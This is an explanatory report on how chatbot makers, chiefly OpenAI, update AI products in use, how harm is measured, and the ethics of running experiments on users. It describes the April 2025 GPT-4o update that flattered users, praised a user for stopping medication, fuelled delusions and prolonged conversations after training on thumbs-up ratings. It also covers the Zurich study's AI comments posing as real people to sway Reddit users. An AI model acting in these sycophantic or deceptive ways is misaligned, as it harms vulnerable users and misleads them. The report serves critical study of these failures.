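# Changing AI products in use without trials or harm monitoring: the ethics and the measurement

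## What does it mean to change an AI product without a trial or harm monitoring?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and converses in everyday language. It runs on a language model, which a company has trained on large amounts of text to produce useful replies. The best known chatbot is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. People use chatbots for homework, programming, health questions, relationship advice and companionship.

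A chatbot's maker can change it overnight for everyone, even after people have come to rely on it. A model update is any change to how a product in use behaves, from a full retraining to one rewritten sentence of instructions. Companies test their updates but rarely publish a comparison of how people fared with the new version and the old one. Harm monitoring means continuously collecting evidence of harm after release, with someone responsible for acting on it. As far as outsiders can tell, it is patchy. These gaps raise the ethical question of whether a company may go ahead with an update anyway, and the practical question of what measurement would catch the harm.

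Both questions matter more because so many people use these products. With a billion users, an update that harms one person in 10,000 harms 100,000 people. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the 900 million reported seven months earlier in its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The true number is probably somewhat lower. As Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts was counted twice. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* cites estimates for May 2026 from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at 662 million (Google's own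 figure was 900 million) and Claude at 245 million. Meta last gave a total for Meta AI in May 2025, when it reported a billion monthly users.

### How companies change a product in use

ChatGPT's changes are the easiest to follow, because the company keeps a dated public log, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Retraining alters the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them on several measures at once (correctness, safety, whether users like them) and adjusts the model to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT, to recognise signs of mental distress and respond to them better.

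Other changes alter a model's instructions or settings but not the model itself. Every conversation starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company writes and the user does not normally see. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model's default personality more conversational. The company can also change how long some models work through a problem before they answer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened this time for one model after observing that users preferred faster replies.

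Routing means that software decides which of several models answers. During 2025 OpenAI began sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason before replying, and in October it switched many of them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI also offers Dots, assistants that can send emails and make purchases on a user's behalf. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that since November 2026 OpenAI has routed their tasks among models that need less computing power than its most capable one. Changing the model behind these assistants can affect what they do with a user's money as well as what they tell the user.

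Companies can also change a chatbot's memory, the store of facts it carries from one conversation to the next. In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced an adjustment to when GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, saves memories. Memory makes testing harder because a model may treat someone with two years of stored conversations differently from a tester with an empty account.

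Companies also remove features. In May 2026 OpenAI took canvas, a tool for writing and coding, out of its GPT-5.5 models. The companion app Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 is a better known and more painful case. A company can also retire a whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in February 2026. Users keep their old conversations, but a different model continues them. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists the default replacements, including those for custom chatbots that users had built.

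How much users learn about a change depends on its kind. Retirements come with advance notice, which in the log was 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Retraining and new system prompts now usually get an entry of a few sentences on the intended improvement. The 22 January entry does not include the new instructions. Canvas users had to read to the second paragraph of a notice about response style to learn about the change to canvas. When routing changes the model, ChatGPT will tell users which one is active if they think to ask.

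OpenAI cut thinking time on 10 January but did not record the change in the log until 4 February, 25 days later. By then it had found that it had also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want the model to reason for longer. OpenAI added that it adjusts such settings based on "ongoing experiments", but did not say who is in them.

OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update, which it expected to be subtle and withdrew within days. It then promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. The announcements became regular, but the log's entries for the Instant models in February, March and May 2026 name no known weaknesses of the new versions. They describe improvements and, in May, the loss of canvas. *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief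 executive, Sam Altman, describing the February update as "not a huge change". That may well be true, but users have no way to check it.

### Three levels of evidence

To find out whether an update is safe, a company can look at the model's outputs, what users do in the app, or what happens in users' lives.

Most testing before release happens at the first level. An offline evaluation tests a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, without real users. OpenAI put these evaluations first when it listed its checks in May 2025, with test sets for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Expert spot checks, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", also belong at this level. In these, experienced staff talk with the new model at length and judge whether it feels right. OpenAI's safety evaluations also examined answers. The ones that could block a launch dealt mostly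 with harm that a malicious user might do, although the company also tested replies to questions about suicide and health. By February 2026 OpenAI had added evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. These improve on single prompts because trouble may develop over many turns, but they still provide evidence only about what the model writes, since a simulated user has no sleep, job or marriage that the conversations could affect.

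At the second level, the company watches users' behaviour. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a random sample of live users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the two groups, usually for a short time. OpenAI's list of checks ends with small A/B tests, which it scores on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of usage. The aggregated data behind reports such as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) are also evidence of what users do. An A/B test is a controlled trial, and its random assignment makes it good at establishing causes, but its weakness is in what the company chooses to score.

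Early access for volunteers is a poorer substitute, because what suits them may not suit the next group of users. Before OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, it refined them with those paying $100. According to Forlini, OpenAI described this first group to reporters as "really eager early adopters".

The third level covers health, relationships, decisions and skills. An outcome study investigates these with information from outside the chat, such as questionnaires, ability tests, medical records or interviews with relatives. It can find benefits as readily as harms. The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which people felt momentarily less lonely after using AI companions. It also notes that advice is meant to change people, so a change in a user does not prove harm. Whoever runs an outcome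 study has to specify beforehand which outcome would count as bad.

Harm monitoring can draw on any of the levels. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. So the company can monitor a product in use and act on what it finds within days. But a flag marks a piece of text, and text that no filter would flag can still harm someone. The definition also requires someone responsible for acting, which is difficult to verify from outside. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, found that the companies wrote little in their technical reports about how they protect individual users, and that none of the four said on its website who was accountable for responsible AI, though such people may exist.

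Critics who call an update "untested" are usually wrong about the first two levels but right about the third. OpenAI's list of checks contains no outcome study, and no entry in its log between August 2025 and August 2026 cites a study of how users fared after a change. In October 2025 OpenAI reported in the log that GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as the slower GPT-5 model did, which is a claim about the model's answers. In February 2026 it justified the previous month's cut in thinking time by citing users' preference for speed.

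Companies might reply that the lower levels predict the higher one, and OpenAI does describe its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to people. A surrogate outcome is an early, easy measure used in place of a later one that matters more. Using one is reasonable if someone has checked that the two are correlated. Using thumbs-up ratings to predict a user's well-being a year later would need its own evidence. Li and colleagues go further, arguing that checks on outputs and studies of users over time establish different things, so neither can replace the other.

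### What counts as the effect of a change

The effect of an update is the difference between what happened to users and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same users had the company not changed the product. In symbols, if Y is some outcome for user *i*, such as a score on a loneliness questionnaire:

effect on user *i* = Y*ᵢ*(new version) − Y*ᵢ*(old version)

For any one person, we can observe what happens over a given month with the new version or with the old one, but not both. A controlled trial instead estimates the average difference across people. If chance alone decides who receives the new version, the two groups start out alike apart from random variation, so the old-version group's outcomes are roughly what the other group's would have been without the change.

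Without such a group, a before-and-after comparison can mislead in either direction. Suppose 4.0% of users report severe loneliness in October, the company updates its chatbot in November, and 5.0% report it in December. If winter would have raised the rate to 4.8% without the update, the update added only 0.2 points, though that is still two million people out of a billion. If the rate would have reached 5.5% without the update, the update helped, even though loneliness rose after it.

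The comparison is with the old version of the product, not with having no chatbot. A chatbot may benefit its users overall even if its latest update harms them, so evidence about the chatbot's overall effect does not settle whether the update is harmful.

### Harm that comes late, in private or with mixed causes

Some harms are hard to detect even with the right definition. The cases below illustrate this difficulty and are not evidence of how common they are.

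Some harms appear only months after a change. A junior programmer, for example, might stop hunting for errors herself once her chatbot becomes much better at fixing them. She would work faster and rate the answers highly, but eight months later she might be unable to find a fault in her own code unaided. In a two-week A/B test, her speed and ratings would have counted as a success. Li and colleagues observe that a gradual shift in someone's confidence or reliance may leave no trace comparable to a dangerous answer, which anyone can copy and inspect. It is also hard to tell which update caused a loss that appears so late. OpenAI's log records at least ten changes to ChatGPT between 10 January and 16 March 2026, though not all of them reached every user.

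Private harm happens where only the user can see it. Li and colleagues imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Suppose that over some weeks the suspicion grows into a delusion that colleagues are plotting against him. He files no complaint, because he feels understood at last, and he may well press thumbs-up. His family never reads the chat. A reviewer who samples one reply finds it kind. The company has the transcripts, but they do not show whether he has stopped going to work.

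Harm from a product change is confounded when an observer can't separate it from the effects of other causes. People may use a chatbot more because they are distressed, for instance after a marriage ends. Heavy users would then look unhappier than light users in the usage data, even if the product did them no harm. Li and colleagues write that if a user grows more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, may be a response to it, or both.

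When a company routes distressed conversations to one model, a simple comparison between models will show more troubled people among that model's users, however well it responds to them. Confounding can also hide harm. If an update hurts some users badly enough that they quit, they drop out of the usage data, and the average among those who remain improves.

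## What went wrong with the ChatGPT update of April 2025?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which it had largely withdrawn by 29 April. The update had made the model strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their own interests. This is the best documented failure of a model update because there are two detailed accounts of it. OpenAI published one on 2 May. The other is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts largely agree on the sequence of events but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before launch.

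### How OpenAI built and tested the update

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

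One of the changes added a new reward to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main measure of a good answer, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user plans to put his savings into a hopeless business. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.4 on expected ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on ratings:

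total score = (1 − *w*) × main measure + *w* × ratings

The frank answer scores higher when *w* = 0.2 (0.72 to 0.66), but the flattering one scores higher when *w* = 0.3 (0.69 to 0.68). Training then makes flattering answers more likely, and repeating this over many prompts can turn a tiny difference in score into a large change in behaviour.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed a fault caused by combining them. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update found a simpler cause: they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

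User approval had shaped GPT-4o long before April. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reproduces in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. The April reward therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

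The finished update did well on most checks. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. By then, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for the product team. In its own account, OpenAI mentions usage patterns only in general terms and does not say that return rates influenced this launch.

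The accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says that some of them found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three of them said that the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

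Both versions could be literally true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test result. Which is closer to the truth matters because the testers needed better tools if they felt only a vague unease, but more authority if they had already named the fault. In both versions, OpenAI weighed their doubts against good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

### Release and withdrawal

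The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. In its log, OpenAI described subtle changes that made GPT-4o "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users began complaining at once. One mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more alarming case, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), a user said he was going to stop taking his medication and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

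OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was quick but could only partly help. The Decoder (2025) cites the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and new instructions cannot simply switch it off. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune quotes Altman's announcement on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

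OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March that was itself too flattering. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by restoring an earlier version, so it adjusted GG's system prompt instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on its next main model, concedes that system prompts have a more limited effect than training. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left a milder form of the same fault.

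### Why the checks did not stop it

The A/B test probably measured correctly whether users liked the new version more, but flattery raises approval, so the fault improved the score. A chatbot that prolongs conversations may similarly raise the share of users who return each day. Adding more participants would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings during training, then used such ratings to judge whether it was ready.

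Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public then ridiculed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation is plausible, since flattery that pleases people at first may annoy them a few days later. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, and OpenAI has not said what share of all users disliked HH. Most users may still have been enjoying it when OpenAI withdrew it, in which case even a longer A/B test might have favoured it.

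The offline evaluations missed the fault because none of the launch tests checked for sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already told models not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so lack of a method is a poor excuse. OpenAI was developing its own sycophancy evaluation and had studied emotional reliance in a trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it had not yet made this research part of its launch process.

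The expert testers noticed that something was off but could not stop the launch. Such a feeling is a weak reason to hold back an update that has passed every measured test. If testers often had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, overruling them was reasonable, but OpenAI has not published how often that happened. It could have delayed the launch for a few days to count how often HH praised obviously bad plans. Instead it relied on user preference, as it had in August 2024, when it announced a GPT-4o update by saying that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed.

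After the launch, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that it did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The two days of monitoring could therefore detect complaints and changes in usage, but would probably have missed a user who was becoming delusional and enjoying the conversation. OpenAI had reason to expect such users. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of the answers disturbed her.

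### Was it enough to catch the fault within days?

OpenAI began reversing the update four days after the rollout started, which counts in its favour. No test finds every fault before release, and a missed fault does less harm if the company can undo the change quickly. But a rollback does not undo what users have already done. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a better model on Tuesday might have come too late for someone who stopped taking medication on the Saturday with the chatbot's encouragement.

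The defence also depends on the fault being obvious. HH's flattery was so ridiculous that people posted examples online. Complaints would not have exposed a fault that users found pleasant, or one that grew too slowly for anyone to connect it with an update.

GG shows how this can happen. OpenAI released this milder version on 27 March, replaced it with the glaring one for about five days, and then made it the default again. The company's log records no retraining of GPT-4o before GPT-5 took over in August, so apart from those five days GG was in use for more than four months.

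OpenAI had also received a different kind of warning. In March, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human ever had, and who believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails had alerted the company to the new behaviour. Because the writers were not complaining, a system that counts complaints would have missed them, and one that counts satisfied users might have counted their conversations as successes. Some of the emails may have concerned a version older than GG.

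Hill and Valentino-DeVries found close to 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway and the reporters had no comparison group. It also omits cases the reporters never heard about. But their article describes harm throughout the spring and summer, and HH was in use for only a few days of that time. If flattery contributed to these crises, most of the harm probably came from versions that OpenAI did not roll back.

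### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

Most of the reforms OpenAI promised in its two statements after the rollback concerned how it tests models and what it tells users.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Improve offline evaluations | Done: new tests cover emotional reliance and long conversations |
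| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good | Hard to verify, because the public log lists only models that launched |
| Add a trial phase for volunteers before some launches | The log mentions no such phase for an update to a ChatGPT model |
| Give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction | OpenAI says it limited the influence of feedback signals, but the log reports no long-term measure |
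| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Partly done: a voice update in June 2025 listed limitations, but the 2026 style updates did not |
| Let users choose among personalities | Done by November 2025 |

Testing for sycophancy is the clearest improvement. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-5's main fast model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. OpenAI also sampled live answers in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. The similar offline and live results suggest that the offline prompts represented real use fairly well. The live comparison also corrects one weakness of the April A/B test, because it measures sycophancy directly.

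These results still share a weakness with the test that HH passed. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score and then reported that sycophancy had fallen. If it used the same scoring method for training and evaluation, the results would miss any kind of flattery that the method overlooked. The figures also measure what the model wrote, not whether its users were better off.

OpenAI has since widened its checks. It introduced further evaluation sets with the October 2025 update to GPT-5, and the simulated conversations it added before GPT-5.3 Instant also cover emotional reliance and self-harm. For GPT-5.5, it also estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content in traffic resembling real use. In May 2025 it had written that there was no such thing as a small launch, and in August 2026 it published safety evaluations for an incremental update to GPT-5.6. By November 2025,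 according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it had not originally promised to do.

The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess, and commercial pressure works against it. In spring 2025 OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy, according to the Journal report that Low reproduces. In October it declared a second, over growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

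In December Altman went further and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on such signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily use. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. That may be enough, since feedback is useful in training as long as other measures can outweigh it, but OpenAI has published too little about how it weighs them for outsiders to judge.

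That same month, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to make the model better. The episode shows that executives could still put deadlines ahead of staff requests for more time. It does not show that OpenAI broke its promise to block launches over bad behaviour, because the report does not say that the employees had found a safety problem.

GPT-4o was still in use after the reforms. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers days later, because some of them missed its warmth or, as OpenAI (2026) put it, needed more time to adapt. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing declining use. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

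A smaller episode suggests that the new checks still miss things. On 16 March 2026, 13 days after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases encourage the user to send another message, and HH had also been too eager to keep a conversation going. OpenAI announced the change but did not say how it had noticed the problem.

Some users say that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five tests in which a reporter got different results. Neither the complaints nor five tests can establish how common the flattery is among a billion users. OpenAI could measure that, as it did when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but its log includes no such figure for any update since.

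## Is it worse to experiment on some users or to change the product for everyone untested?

A company with an untested update can give it to a random sample of users and compare them with the rest, or give it to everyone. The random test tends to cause more outrage when users find out. The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer thinks this outrage is often misplaced. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she attributes it to an "A/B illusion", the mistake of finding it more suspect to compare A with B than to impose A on everybody without a test.

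### Meyer's argument

Companies, hospitals and governments constantly introduce practices whose effects nobody knows. Regulators require evidence before a new drug is released, but Meyer notes that for most innovations no such requirement exists or could feasibly exist. Such practices will often go untested unless they are tested in use.

People can't give informed consent to an untested practice either, because its effects are unknown. *Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015) quotes an op-ed in which Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris point out that when Facebook started, it gave people a new way to share emotional news, with unknown effects on their moods. If lack of consent is an objection to a trial, it is equally an objection to launching a product untested.

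Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, imagines a chief executive who worries that some employees save too little for retirement. She could send everyone the usual letter about the company's savings plan, or a new letter that also says what colleagues of the same age are saving. The next premise is that if it would be acceptable to send either letter to everyone, then tossing a coin to decide who gets which treats nobody unacceptably.

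However, she can learn which letter works only by tossing the coin. If she sends everyone the new letter and savings rise, the cause could be a good year on the stock market. So the trial wrongs no individual more than the untested policy does, and it also lets her find out which letter works. Meyer concludes that the trial is generally the better choice.

A trial can also expose fewer people to harm. If an update would harm 100,000 of a billion users, a trial on 1% of users would harm about 1,000, and the company could stop there if the trial revealed the problem. A trial doesn't have this advantage when it tests something that all users already have.

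Meyer limits the argument to low-risk trials of how a practice affects the people who live with it, so that those who bear the risk also stand to benefit. It applies only when asking for consent would threaten the validity of the result, not when asking would merely be a nuisance. She also accepts that a company can sometimes do better than either option by abandoning the practice or testing it on small groups before launch. Running a trial of every change would be impractical, but she thinks makers of digital products have a stronger obligation to run trials because their products are quick and cheap to test.

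### Do people really judge this way?

Public scandals are poor evidence of what most people think of experiments, because people who don't mind an experiment rarely say so. Meyer, Heck and colleagues therefore ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). The studies covered nine domains, from health care to the design of autonomous vehicles. Each participant read about one of three decisions: adopting policy A for everyone, adopting policy B for everyone, or randomly assigning people to A or B and comparing the results. They then rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

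In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of precautions that prevent deadly infections. Printing them on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average and displaying them on posters scored 4.35, but a trial comparing the two scored 2.74. Health professionals showed the same pattern.

In four of the studies, the researchers classified participants' explanations for their ratings. Among those who read about a trial, 18% complained about missing consent or notice, and 24% objected to experimentation itself, for example by saying that the trial treated people like guinea pigs. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy complained about missing consent or notice, although the policy descriptions did not mention consent either.

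Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that such results can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose a host has 100 guests, of whom 30 cannot tolerate dairy and a different 30 are allergic to peanuts. Serving everyone a dairy dessert draws 30 objections, and so does serving everyone a peanut dessert. Assigning the desserts by coin toss draws 60, because each of those guests might get the wrong one. In general:

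share objecting to the trial = share objecting to A + share objecting to B − share objecting to both

If the two intolerances were unrelated, 9 guests would have both and 51 would object to the trial. If the same 30 guests had both, only those 30 would object.

The results that Meyer and colleagues report for seven of their scenarios fit this explanation fairly well:

| Scenario | Objected to A | Objected to B | A plus B | Objected to the trial |
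|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

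Objections to the trial exceeded the sum of objections to policies A and B only for poverty relief, by 0.3 points. But the sum is the most the dessert effect can explain, since it assumes that nobody objected to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap by pairing ratings of A and B from different participants, using new data from 99 people on how similarly one person rates both. The trials then scored 3.48 on average and the worse policy in each pair 3.44, which left no sign of aversion to the trials.

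In one of the other two scenarios, they argued, the hospital director who runs a trial appears to know of two life-saving measures and to withhold one from each patient. In the other, a doctor compares two blood pressure drugs by prescribing them at random. They argued that he seems unsure how to treat his patients only in the trial version, where he may also be breaking the law.

Meyer and colleagues did not accept that their analysis was wrong, and some of them collected data that could address the statistical objection. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate policy A, policy B and the trial side by side in five scenarios. In four of them, people on average rated the trial below whichever policy they liked less. For retirement plans, the trial scored 3.36 and the less-liked policy 3.77.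 Autonomous vehicles were the exception, with 3.62 for the trial and 3.31 for the less-liked policy.

Across the five scenarios, 24% of participants called the trial inappropriate but did not call either policy inappropriate, which the dessert effect cannot explain. Yet 37% ranked the trial best of the three options, and 59% did so for the drug comparison. The objections to the wording still apply when people rate the options side by side, so some may have been reacting to what the description implied about the doctor or the director.

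Researchers have since disagreed about how general the reaction is. Nina Mažar and two colleagues repeated one of the original studies and ran six modified versions, and in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023) they doubt that the finding extends to other settings. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repetition reproduced the original result perfectly. The modified versions changed so many details at once that their mixed results are hard to interpret.

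People may also disapprove of a trial and still choose it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, only 39% of participants picked a trial of two ways to promote the programme. In a separate group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the trial, and so did 67% of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. These participants might later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to value the information a trial would produce. But raising the chance of that opportunity from 10% to 90% made no clear difference to their choices.

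The evidence still shows that a sizeable minority of people disapprove of some trials even though they accept both of the policies being compared. The size of that minority depends on the scenario and the question, and none of these studies covered a chatbot update. Decision-makers may still fear this disapproval. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies found it easier to roll out programmes with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase them in for study.

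The surveys cannot show that the people who object are mistaken. Some real trials have features that Meyer's retirement letters lack.

### What critics dislike about corporate experiments

Critics object that users have not consented, that nobody independent has reviewed the test, and that the company is often trying to get people to use the product more.

Companies run too many tests to seek consent for each. Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, reports that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016. On any given day, a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing took part in about 15 experiments. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that the risk is usually minimal, but that platforms do not ask for consent and rarely tell users about the tests.

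In the best known example, Facebook and researchers from Cornell University altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, another saw fewer with negative words, and control groups had posts withheld at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote roughly one fewer positive word per thousand, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly fewer negative words. The researchers took this as evidence that emotions spread through the network. The published results caused an uproar because nobody had asked the users for permission.

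Meyer defends the experiment's purpose. For years, researchers had disagreed about whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives or friends' gloomy posts made them gloomy. Facebook could run a trial large enough to find out. But she thinks the researchers should have sought an independent review and told the participants afterwards. The outcome they measured was also a weak proxy for mood, since people may match the tone of the posts they read without feeling any different.

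Meyer's 2018 chapter discusses broad consent, in which people agree once to certain kinds of future study rather than to each study separately. Consent to ordinary terms of service means little, because almost nobody reads them, but a chatbot company could ask for broad consent in a separate research agreement and check with a short quiz that users had understood it. If the company then studies only the users who agree, its results may not apply to everyone, because those users may differ from the rest. If it makes agreement a condition of use, people who depend on the product have little choice.

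Independent review might catch some bad experiments, but a University of Zurich study shows its limits. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers randomly varied how the AI argued. Some comments were generic, some used personal details that another model had inferred from the user's past posts, and some imitated comments that had succeeded on the forum. In the draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

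The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. They abandoned publication after the outcry. Meyer had warned in 2015 that US review boards almost never check whether researchers follow the approved plan.

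Her argument does not justify the Zurich study. Nobody had planned to impose these fake personas on the whole forum, so the trial did not replace an untested launch. It exposed users to a risk they would not otherwise have faced, and they had little to gain.

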